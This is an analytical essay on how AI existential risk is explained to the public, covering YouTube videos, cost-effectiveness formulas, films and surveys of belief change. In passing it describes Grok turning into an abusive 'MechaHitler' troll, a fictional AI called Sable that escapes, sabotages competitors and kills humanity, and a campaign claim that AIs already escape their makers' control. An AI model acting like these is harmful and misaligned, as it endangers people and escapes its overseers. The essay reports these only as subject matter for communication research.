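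The film leaves out defences. Paul Scharre, who studies military uses of AI, objected that it assumed governments would mass-produce such drones and fail to protect people from them. Russell and colleagues published a rebuttal. The film's audience is hard to separate from that of the institute's other work. A commenter on a cost comparison of AI safety videos said the institute's three most watched videos, which cover slaughterbots and nuclear war, together had about 12 million views.

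### A story first, then the argument

In July 2025, 80,000 Hours launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel hosted by Aric Floyd. Its first long video, "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", retells the scenario *AI 2027* with a board game, dramatic lighting and a presenter who used to act. The team had hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views and got millions. In a comment on the launch announcement, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, one person who had already read the scenario said the video moved them more than the text.

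A story holds attention without giving people reasons to believe it. One critic complained that the video made no argument. A commenter on *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* objected that the video also lacked important caveats, which ought to be prominent in any discussion of *AI 2027*. This omission is worse for a scenario tied to a date, because a gripping retelling is likely to leave out the forecasters' doubts about that date.

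The second video, released that October, covered a real incident. In a few hours, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, had gone from a fairly neutral commentator to what the launch post, *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, called a "sexually harassing, Nazi-minded troll". It called itself MechaHitler. The change of subject brought different complaints. People had called the first video too speculative, whereas some thought the second was too hard on Musk and others thought it was too soft. People accused both videos of fear-mongering, even though the second was about something that had happened.

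By March 2026 the first video had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million. Yet Messinger and Floyd (2026) wrote in *New Video* that they had been "circling around the central message". They wanted to present at least one complete argument for how people might lose control of AI, resulting in existential risk. Yudkowsky and Soares had just published one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the team made a video about that argument. 80,000 Hours advertises the video on its page *Our videos* with the line "The core argument is simpler than you'd expect."

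The makers still told a story, adapting the book's tale of Sable, an AI that escapes, and putting the argument around it. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours. The team also spoke to people with other views, including the Democratic congressman Bill Foster and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. In the video, the team told viewers where it disagreed with the book. This improves on the first video because viewers learn that informed people accept some steps of the argument and reject others.

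It was also harder to follow. One viewer praised the production but thought the video too technical for a general audience, and asked whether the makers had tested it on one. Another could not tell how Sable had stopped its competitors, why its virus killed only a tenth of humanity, or why it later wiped out the rest. Both commented on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users mostly know the subject, so newcomers probably had trouble following it too.

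### Nine minutes a view

80,000 Hours has published unusually detailed figures for its first two videos. They date from December 2025.

| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | about 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Estimated cost, with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

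The 8.9 million views add up to 1.4 million hours, or about 9.4 minutes a view. The same calculation for the MechaHitler video gives 9.3 minutes. (A commenter on the retrospective put the averages at about 10 and 13.5 minutes, but the second figure doesn't fit the published hours.) Nine minutes is a long time to spend on an introduction to AI risk found by chance, though it is less than a third of the video.

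Average watch time doesn't show how many people reached the video's ending, where *AI 2027* divides into catastrophe and survival. In a hypothetical audience where one viewer in five watches all 34 minutes and the other four leave after three, the average is 0.2 × 34 + 0.8 × 3 = 9.2 minutes, though nobody watched for nine. Those who left early may have seen only that AI is advancing quickly.

View counts also depend on thumbnails, promotion and the popularity of the subject. The team makes dozens of thumbnails, the small pictures people click on, for every video. It makes most of them after release and runs each test for about six hours, according to *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*. Large lettering does well, and graphs do surprisingly well. The team also announced its first video in a newsletter that went to 500,000 people. Videos on *AI 2027* were popular on other channels too.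 The BBC's was unusually successful, and one from the channel Species reached 8 million views in three weeks, according to *Should other EA cause areas try to copy the recent success*. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) The MechaHitler video had a smaller audience, but those who clicked on it stayed for a larger share of it, so its view count doesn't show that a real incident is a worse way to explain AI risk than a scenario.

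The video cost 11 cents per hour of viewing, which looks very low beside the $18 per hour of engagement that 80,000 Hours spent overall in 2024 (about $10.4 million for 579,000 hours). But an hour of video may be worth less than an hour of reading, because most viewers are less like the readers 80,000 Hours wants and they watch passively. The team's estimates of its value range from a third to one three-hundredth of an hour of reading. The equivalent of an hour of reading would therefore cost between 33 cents and $33, and the team would still consider $33 reasonable. More accurate view counts would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about how much an hour of viewing is worth.

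The video makers at 80,000 Hours say they know little about who watches or whether watching changes what anyone does, but the organisation still doubled its permanent video staff (*Half-year update*, 2026). The team wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but wasn't sure how. For the March video, it built a web page to help viewers choose a next step, and one person complained that the page offered too little to anyone who didn't want to work in AI safety.

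### A price for attention

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to compare channels by the same method. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that once questioned the Singularity Institute, ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen wanted a similar unit for work on AI safety, and they started with YouTube because the numbers were easy to get. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

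views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the minutes that people actually watched. The others are judgments.

- Qa is the quality of the audience. An average person anywhere in the world counts as 1, and someone with more influence or more relevant talent counts for more. An audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
- Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well it gets across and how much it matters. The average Robert Miles video scores 1. If a minute of Miles is worth two minutes of another video, the other video scores 0.5.
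- Qm is alignment, here meaning how closely the message matches what the person doing the rating wants viewers to hear. It runs from −1 to 1. A donor who most wants people to change careers might give a video about pausing AI 0.5, and one who wants the opposite of its message would give it −1.

Miles's own channel is a good example because he responded to the estimates with better data. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that the channel had 31.6 million viewer minutes. They gave his audience a 12 and his videos a 1 on each of the other factors, which makes 379 million adjusted minutes. They estimated the cost at $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years, so each dollar bought about 380 adjusted minutes.

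Miles replied that people had watched his channel for 46.4 million minutes. He estimated another 97.3 million for his Computerphile videos, which the pair had missed. He also thought his funding had come to only about $300,000, a figure he got from an AI research tool after failing to remember it. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include work Miles had done unpaid. The same factors then give very different answers:

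| | Minutes watched | Cost | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | about 380 |
| Miles's data, own channel | 46.4 million | $300,000 | about 1,860 |
| With Computerphile | 143.7 million | $300,000 | about 5,750 |
| With Computerphile and unpaid work | 143.7 million | $1 million | about 1,720 |

Even if Miles's audience score of 12 is accepted, the result varies by a factor of fifteen. That score came partly from asking around fifty people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. But Abramovitch had met about 46 of them at a venue and a regular social evening in San Francisco, and he accepted that this biased the answers. Miles was also the first to make such videos, and for years almost the only one. Rational Animations, which had spent nearly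 $4.4 million, scored 4 for its audience and ranked eighth.

The estimates are still useful as a rough guide to spending. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people an average worldwide wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 24 after adjusting for its mostly American audience. Making a video that people choose to watch appears to be far more cost-effective than buying their attention, and that would remain true even if the estimates were fairly inaccurate.

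The formula is much less useful for judging explanations. Fidelity is supposed to cover whether the message got through, but Abramovitch and Chen scored it by watching the videos themselves and did not ask viewers what instrumental convergence was. A long, popular video that the rater liked could therefore score well even if it left every viewer with a false belief.

Watch time also doesn't track how many viewers act. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations released a video whose main point was that emailing a politician about AI takes 17 seconds. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, a rate of at least 2.5%. A Rational Animations video made with the same campaign group, ControlAI, had about eighteen times as many views but led to many fewer emails. Michaël Trazzi, who makes films and clips about AI risk, concluded that the formula should include a term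 for how many viewers do what a video asks. That would make the formula more useful to campaigners, but Siliconversations would score well for asking clearly, whether or not its viewers understood what they were writing about. The new term would also miss slower effects, such as when a student watches Miles at seventeen and changes career at twenty-five.

### Clips against long videos

Abramovitch and Chen found that videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than podcasts or short clips. Trazzi had a stake in the result because he was posting short interview clips on TikTok. He showed that the pair had undercounted his viewing time by a factor of almost ten, and that a dollar had bought about 160 minutes of viewing instead of 18. He also thought they had overrated podcasts, because viewers of his own most popular ones watched 12% of them on average, not the third that the pair usually assumed.

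The choice of unit matters even more than the data, because long videos rank higher when measured by minutes than by views. When another commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's clips came first with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36 and Miles with 7.

One commenter preferred 100 million people watching a two-minute introduction to 4 million watching for an hour. The total viewing time is similar, at 200 million and 240 million minutes. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but said he would take the hour if 5 or 6 million people watched it. The underlying disagreement is about whether the fiftieth minute of a video is worth as much as the first. If it is worth less, and the value of a view grows with the logarithm of 1 plus the minutes watched, then an hour is worth 3.7 two-minute clips instead of 30, and the 100 million short views are worth nearly seven times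 as much as the 4 million long ones.

Most of a video's effect on whether people know that some experts fear AI probably comes in the first minute. The standard argument takes longer to follow because each step depends on the one before, and a viewer may not see why a machine might resist being switched off until the twentieth minute. Abramovitch asked when anyone had last taken action because of a video lasting under a minute. Drew Spartz, who runs Species, pointed out that advertisers also seem to value long videos more, since a view of a short clip earns its maker between a tenth and a hundredth of what a view of a long video does. But advertisers pay for sales, which are a poor measure of whether viewers understood an argument.

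Clips can lead people to longer material. Trazzi's most viewed clip, which showed former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had 1.4 million views. About 15.5% of viewers watched to the end, and 11,000 people, or 0.8%, began following Trazzi. Defenders of clips add that after someone watches one, TikTok or YouTube offers them more on the same subject. This is plausible, but followers of a clip channel mostly get more clips, and Trazzi didn't report how many went on to anything longer.

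### From the cinema to an advertisement

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas in March 2026. The director Daniel Roher investigates AI risk while he and his partner prepare for a baby, and he interviews Yudkowsky among others, according to 4o4-ai's *MIRI Newsletter 125*. His fatherhood gives viewers who have never thought about AI a reason to care about the risk, but it doesn't explain the technology. A question-and-answer post accompanies the film, evidently for viewers who still have questions after seeing it. 4o4-ai's *The AI Doc* summarises the post, which covers how developers train an AI, why they can't reliably explain its behaviour and how AI might improve itself.

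MIRI (2026) had no part in making the film but urged supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend and bring friends and family, because cinemas are more likely to keep showing a film that opens well. The film sold around 80,000 tickets in ten days. Its team told MIRI that this beat what an average documentary earns in its whole run, though MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* said the film had not reached a critical mass. Even at two hours a ticket, those sales come to 160,000 hours, about a ninth of what the *AI 2027* video had by December. Cinema audiences do stay to the end, and some people brought relatives who would never have clicked on a video about superintelligence. But because supporters helped to assemble the audience, ticket sales are a poor measure of how much the public wanted to see the film.

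By contrast, MIRI's "Do Not Accept" (November 2026) is a short film made for cinemas with the agency Don't Panic, accompanied by outdoor advertising in New York. Its premise is that AI companies have signed everyone up to terms nobody agreed to. The film presents artificial superintelligence as a threat to everything viewers love and directs them to a website.

On the website, *Do not accept* gives its reasons as five terms, each with sources: AIs are already escaping their makers' control, nobody understands how they work, companies keep breaking safety promises, the result "will very likely kill everyone", and no company can stop because another might get there first. The attack on Hugging Face supports the first term well enough. The fourth is less well supported. The first item under it is the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, which gave no odds.

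rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argued that the film would convince few people who didn't already know the subject. It never defines superintelligence, and neither does the website. Viewers might even take the word for the Trump administration's "Super Intelligence", which since September has been its name for AI in general. More seriously, the film makes people feel that extinction would be terrible, which they already believed, and then asks them to oppose superintelligence without showing how one leads to the other. rcc compared it to an advertisement that announced "The scientists are trying to kill you" and gave a web address.

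Other forum users disagreed. Caleb Biddulph replied that the name is self-explanatory and that many people respond better when the emotion comes first and the arguments later. He added that people know from *The Terminator* how AI might kill everyone. rcc agreed that emotional appeals can work but said that people who know AI mainly from useless helpdesk chatbots would find the leap to *The Terminator* far-fetched. Seth Herd thought almost any advertisement was better than none, because a cause that nobody advertises looks like one few people care about.

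Herd's point is reasonable for people who have already heard the argument and need reminding. Biddulph's is riskier, because an audience that has to fill in the missing step from *The Terminator* will imagine a machine that hates people, which is the picture that people introducing the topic have been trying to correct since Bostrom's paperclips. One more sentence, saying that companies are trying to build machines more capable than any person and don't know how to control them, would have addressed most of rcc's complaint. Forum readers gave rcc's post a good score for being worth reading and a negative one for agreement, but they all knew what superintelligence meant before they saw the film.

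## Do introductory explanations change what the public believes?

Introductory explanations usually change people's beliefs by a modest amount, at least for the few minutes after they read one. In most tests that asked people for their p(doom) before and after, the average rose by between 1 and 11 percentage points. But most of the tests were small, few had a control group, and several came from people who want the public to worry. Estimates of p(doom) are also so unstable that changing the answer format can move them more than any argument has.

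### Ten arguments and one about music

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists short arguments with objections under each one. According to the "second species" argument, for example, humans dominate other animals because they are better at thinking and working together, so an AI that was better at both than humans would dominate them. One objection is that elephants are much cleverer than beetles but have not obviously dominated them.

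The group wondered whether the arguments it found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. It polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports the results. Respondents gave their p(doom), defined as the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their p(doom) again.

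The first poll presented the arguments with objections to them. Of 40 respondents, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 80 polls. When AI Impacts removed the objections, estimates rose overall. In the main poll, 20% of respondents raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it, and the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. This result is weak because, by the same calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large between rises and falls about one time in 14.

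The objections probably caused the reversal, though AI Impacts compared separate polls and did not randomly choose who saw the objections. This is awkward for anyone who writes introductions, because a fair introduction includes the objections. The first poll also ended with the objections and did not answer them. One reader suggested adding a reply to each, as Scott Alexander had done in his FAQ. Without a poll that includes replies, it is hard to know whether people found the objections convincing or were just reassured that some existed.

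AI Impacts also included a decoy, an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Only two of the real arguments did worse at raising p(doom). Respondents may have meant that it was a good argument about music. If so, "compelling" is a poor guide to whether a text has made a case for danger. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their p(doom) from 26% to zero.

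The arguments that raised p(doom) most were about human affairs getting out of control: people using AI to bring about a future that others would hate, dangerous new tools, and events moving too fast for anyone to steer. Arguments about AI as a rival to humanity came next. However, only about 45 people read each argument, so a few unusual answers could change the order.

### Why expert opinion did worst

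The least successful argument was that experts are worried. This surprised AI Impacts, because people constantly use it in public to justify concern about extinction. A reader suggested a likely explanation, which is that many respondents were already more worried than the experts. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign, but before reading anything, respondents had given an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

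Suppose that people who hear an expert estimate of 5% move three-tenths of the way towards it (an invented fraction). Their new estimate is then 0.7 × their old one + 0.3 × 5%.

- Someone who started at 24% falls to 18.3%.
- Someone who started at 11% falls to 9.2%.
- Someone who started at 1% rises to 2.2%.

If the same sentence alarmed sceptics and reassured people who were already worried, the fall in estimates should be smaller among groups that started with lower ones. AI Impacts has posted its data, so readers can check this.

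A fall of this kind isn't necessarily a failure, because it is sensible for someone who put the risk at 24% to lower their estimate after learning that the typical expert says 5%. The argument failed to persuade, but it may have informed people better than the others did. The later version of the list gives the experts' figure as 0.4% to 5%, which would presumably lower most people's estimates further.

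Expert agreement can also make people more hopeful about AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI. The conclusions people draw from an appeal to experts seem to depend on what the experts believe and what the audience already believed. The Center for AI Safety's statement avoided the problem with the 5% figure by giving no probability.

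### Sliders, buttons and text boxes

AI Impacts had some people type their estimates, some drag a slider and some press a button for a range, such as 5–25%. Slider users' estimates changed more, both up and down, likely because it is hard to land on the same number twice without remembering it. Some apparent changes of mind therefore probably came from imprecise dragging.

People switched between buttons for probability ranges about as often as they changed a typed number. This puzzled AI Impacts, because buttons should hide changes within a range, such as from 8% to 20%. Buttons also produced substantially lower initial estimates. Seeing the options "less than 1%" and "1–5%" may have made a small answer feel more acceptable.

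Researchers then have to turn each range into a single number to calculate an average. AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean, which for 5–25% is √(5 × 25), or about 11%. The ordinary midpoint would be 15%. The choice of method therefore changes the reported average even when people's answers are the same.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, found a far larger difference in a survey. It asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median estimate was 2%. In a follow-up, it asked for the odds as "1 in X", after showing examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median was then 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Neither figure should be taken as what people really believe, because a percentage scale draws attention to numbers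 between 1 and 99, and examples about lightning to tiny ones.

People who have never thought about a question make up an answer from whatever is in front of them. Even when a question is asked in only one format, the results can misrepresent what the typical person thinks. Rethink Priorities found that Americans' median estimate of the risk was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. One reader of AI Impacts' post doubted that the world would look as it does if the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. The 2026 poll that Jain reported partly supports this doubt, because far more voters called extinction from AI likely than put AI among their top two issues.

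Asking people the same questions before and after an introductory explanation removes part of the problem, because the change in their answers may be informative even if the answers themselves are not. But if someone's first answer was close to a guess, it takes very little to change it.

### News articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, wants more of the public to know about existential risk. Its *Paper Summary* (2023) describes a study in which Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants read an existing article or watched an existing video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning or a 500-word version of the argument from Vox. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

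The other main measure was less sound. Participants listed three events that might cause human extinction, before and after. If they added AI or moved it up the list, the study counted this as increased awareness, and an average of 40% met this test. But someone who has just watched a clip about AI causing human extinction will probably list AI. Doing so shows that they paid attention, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't show that the clip convinced them.

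The study also counted people whose estimate fell as "no effect", along with those whose estimate did not change. By that rule, the main AI Impacts poll would have been effective for 20% of its readers, and the 15% whose estimates fell would have been counted as unaffected. The rise in the average from 13.5% to 20.3% does account for falls, but there was no control group, so some of the rise may come from answering the question twice or from guessing what the researchers hoped to hear.

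Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, but the videos and articles had different content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format. A famous name doesn't explain the results either, since the CNN clip about Hawking did unusually well but a CNBC article mostly about him did not.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. Estimates rose after every item. The largest average rise, 11 points, followed Yudkowsky's *Time* article calling for a shutdown of advanced AI development, probably the most extreme text in the set. Another *Time* article, by Roman Yampolskiy and Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, produced one of the smallest rises, about 4 points. Participants' concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

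With 50 people per item, the ranking is weak evidence that bluntness works. If individual changes typically vary by 20 points around their average (an assumption, but a modest one for p(doom)), the margin of error on each item's result is about 5.5 points either way, so the difference between the two *Time* articles could be luck. The result is better evidence against the common fear that a blunt warning makes most readers recoil and lower their estimates, which didn't happen, at least among these paid survey-takers.

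The Observatory thought that trust in the source mattered. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News, whose two items changed fewer people's lists of threats. But the Fox video raised participants' estimates by about 8 points, roughly as much as *The Economist* did. To separate the effect of the source from that of the message, researchers would have to put different names on the same text. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's environmental effects on 2,142 Americans and found that the messenger made very little difference. People may be warier of the source when the message is about extinction, but the Observatory's data can't show whether they are.

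The participants were also unrepresentative of the public. Both Observatory studies used Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. A commenter on *Paper Summary* pointed out that Prolific users tend to be more liberal and better educated than the population.

Researchers get more impressive numbers when they ask people afterwards whether they have changed their minds. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 people each spend about three minutes reading one of four short texts, and 79% then said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. Twenty of the participants were friends and family. Nobody gave an opinion beforehand, so the 79% is based on how people described their own reactions to a text Wilson had just asked them to read.

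Wilson also cited a "moderate" effect, Cohen's *f* of 0.228, as confirmation that short texts shift opinion. But this statistic measures how much the four texts differed in their effects, so it would have been zero if all four had frightened everyone equally. Wilson acknowledged that the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### An hour at Harvard

The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 heard a much longer explanation. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One of Kestin's counterarguments was that chatbots might understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

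Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%, while the average rose only 6.4 points. The median rose more because of how answers were recorded. People chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could take only seven values. When the middle answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, the median jumped 20 points. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

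People who said that they had known less beforehand moved further:

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The result in the expert row comes from two people changing their answers. The rest of the pattern is plausible, since newcomers had heard fewer of the arguments. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and listeners who had just found the talk eye-opening might have decided that they had known only a little before it. That would produce some of the same pattern even if newcomers were no easier to persuade.

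There are reasons for caution beyond the self-selected audience and the lack of a control group. Forty people answered the first survey but could not be matched to a second. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave or skip the second survey, the reported average rise is too high. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper about its effects, though the answers were anonymous, so respondents had less pressure to please him.

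Both audiences heard objections, but estimates fell in the first AI Impacts poll and rose at Harvard. One possible reason is that Soares was at Harvard to answer the objections, while nobody answered them in the poll. The audiences were too different to prove this, but it fits the reader's suggestion that an introduction should reply to the objections it raises.

### A test with a proper comparison

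Researchers at Georgia State University ran the strongest of these experiments, published in *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024 they surveyed 3,165 Americans, matched to the census on age, sex, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group read nothing else, a second also read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits, and a third also read a 405-word one about its risks. The two articles covered much the same topics. On education, for example, the benefits article described AI giving every pupil a personal tutor, while the risks article described pupils no longer learning to write.

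On a seven-point scale of whether AI would be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and the quality of life, readers of the risk article scored 0.80 points lower than the group that read only the definition. Their support for developing AI was 0.67 points lower, and their support for federal regulation was 0.21 points higher. The benefits article raised expectations by 0.40 points and support for development by 0.24, which were smaller effects than the risk article's, and it didn't reduce support for regulation.

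Readers of the risk article also became slightly more inclined to think that science creates new problems instead of solving old ones, a shift of 0.22 points. People who write about AI risk have some reason to be concerned about this, because they usually rely on scientists to make their case.

AI risk has a wider meaning here than in the other tests. The article dealt mainly with lost jobs, surveillance, errors and unfeeling machines, and the survey had no question about p(doom). The experiment therefore shows that a short text can change attitudes to AI, but not that it can make extinction believable. The researchers also weakened the random assignment by removing anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, because this rule could not apply to the control group, which had no article to read. The reading groups ended up with 829 and 877 people and the control group with 1,330. If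 the rule caused much of that difference, the experiment compared people willing to spend time reading with a control group that had not been screened for this.

An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), found a much smaller effect from a single sentence. Among people who read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", 55% supported developing it, compared with 58% of those who read no such sentence and 59% of those who read a hopeful one. The sentence mentioned extinction and the later article mostly did not, but the article was also about twenty times longer and gave examples, so the two experiments can't show which difference mattered.

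### Why the results differ so much

| Test | People | What they saw | Comparison group | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, main poll | 500 | One short argument | A text about music | p(doom) up 1.3 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, first study | 500 | A real article or video | None | Extinction estimate up 6.8 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, second study | 350 | A real article or video | None | Extinction estimate up 4 to 11 points |
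| Kestin and Soares | 89 | An hour-long event | None | p(doom) up 6.4 points |
| Georgia State University | about 3,000 | A mock news article | A definition of AI | Support for AI down 0.67 on a 7-point scale |

The shortest and driest material had the smallest effect. AI Impacts' arguments were a few numbered lines with no stories or examples, whereas the Observatory used the work of professional journalists. The questions also differed. AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment if humanity develops very advanced AI, the Observatory asked about extinction within a century, and people in the Harvard survey were told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who thinks that very advanced AI is unlikely but would be deadly could give three different answers without contradicting themselves.

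Comparison groups matter at least as much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gave some AI experts an ordinary news article as a baseline. The Observatory and Harvard studies had no such baseline, so part of the rises they found might have come from reading any text about AI.

None of these studies checked whether people had understood what they read. AI Impacts came closest by asking, "Do you understand this argument?", but a person who has misunderstood will often say yes. A single factual question, such as whether the danger in the text required a machine that hates people, would have been more useful. Without one, a reader who pictured the Terminator and a reader who could explain instrumental convergence would both count as successes if their estimates rose by 10 points.

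### How long the effects last

None of the studies contacted people again later, either. The Observatory cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect tends to persist. Experiments on political persuasion by AI give some idea of how long effects might last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot trying to persuade them, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that 14% of the AI's effect remained among 2,782 people contacted again five to ten months after a conversation, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

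If the Observatory's 6.8-point rise faded at those rates, between 2.4 and 2.9 points would remain after a month and about one point after most of a year. The comparison is rough because those people were arguing with a chatbot, not watching the news. The effect of an explanation of AI risk might last longer if later events keep reminding people of it, or fade faster because the subject never comes up at work.

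People in a survey also give a text more attention than they would at home. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compares the two settings directly. In a single survey session, a chatbot that openly argued about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, shifted people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, a large effect for one conversation. In the field, a chatbot worked such arguments into people's ordinary conversations for eight weeks. The estimated effect on how people would vote on the proposal was one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. The second chatbot was at a disadvantage because it had to wait for an opening, but introductory articles about AI have a similar disadvantage because they depend on strangers noticing them.

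Meanwhile, public opinion has been changing without researchers' intervention. In the Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI among three possible causes of human extinction, before seeing any material, was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024. It then reached 24% in a survey of 300 people for *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). The Observatory calls the method rough and says some participants contradicted themselves, but the upward trend is probably real. In September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

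Most of the experiments therefore tested explanations on people who had heard less about the subject than a typical reader has now. At Harvard, the views of those who had already heard a great deal shifted by 3 points, a quarter of the shift among those who had heard only a little. An article that added 7 points in 2022 might add fewer today because more of its readers would already know the information in it.

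## Should an explanation open with extinction, everyday concerns or a recent incident?

Many people see only the first lines of an article or the first minute of a video, so those who explain AI risk argue about what belongs there. Two studies are directly relevant, and both suggest starting with something familiar. The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants more public pressure over AI, had Americans choose between short messages. Engagious, a research firm, tested a longer script on focus groups. Both sought ways to build support for AI rules, and neither compared different openings to the same explanation.

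### Jobs first, extinction last

Seismic and its partners ran their MaxDiff test on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling.

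In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, jobs came first among the six themes and children second. Weapons scored modestly, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk did worst. According to the abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking of the individual messages is unlikely to be luck. Each respondent saw 60 messages in all, so each of the 18 appeared about 3,500 times across the survey. The ranking of the themes is less certain, because each theme had only three messages and one bad message could lower the whole theme's rank. This happened to mental health, where a message in the voice of somebody whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real did very badly. Respondents picked the other two mental health messages as strongest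 about as often as weakest. Better messages about extinction might also have scored higher, though Seismic found that the theme of a message mattered more than the tactic, such as describing a risk or telling a story.

### What last place means

Suppose two people each have a 10% chance of signing a petition about AI before they read anything. The table shows what each of four messages would do to that chance. (The figures are invented.)

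| Message | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 30% | 12% |
| Children | 28% | 11% |
| Weapons | 26% | 10% |
| Extinction | 24% | 5% |

Both people pick jobs as the strongest message and extinction as the weakest, so their MaxDiff answers are identical. But the extinction message more than doubles the first person's chance of signing and halves the second person's. A campaigner would want to show it only to the first person, but couldn't tell from the survey which person that was.

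Every question produces one vote for "strongest" and one for "weakest". If a message's score is its "strongest" votes minus its "weakest" votes, the scores of all 18 messages must add up to zero, so some will fall below zero even if all of them work.

Forced choices can also make small differences look large. If everyone finds jobs very slightly more compelling than extinction, jobs wins every time the two compete. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a study that avoided this problem by having 403 participants rate 16 concerns separately. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control stood out, and most of the others clustered together. The study measured worry, not willingness to act, so it doesn't contradict Seismic's ranking, but it suggests that the gaps between many of these concerns may be narrower than a ranking implies.

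We can learn even less from the Seismic test about whether a message informs people, because nobody asked respondents what the extinction messages claimed. Someone might understand those messages and still prefer a petition about jobs because its demands are easier to imagine. The test also used isolated sentences, and one that does badly in a grid of four could still be a good first line if it makes people curious enough to read on.

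### Why extinction might put people off

Two of the three psychological reasons the Seismic paper gives for its result are that people avoid thoughts of death and that they underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI advances very quickly seems unrealistic to them. For example, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) notes that the length of the tasks AI can complete alone has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate it grows about 380-fold in five years, far more than most people would guess.

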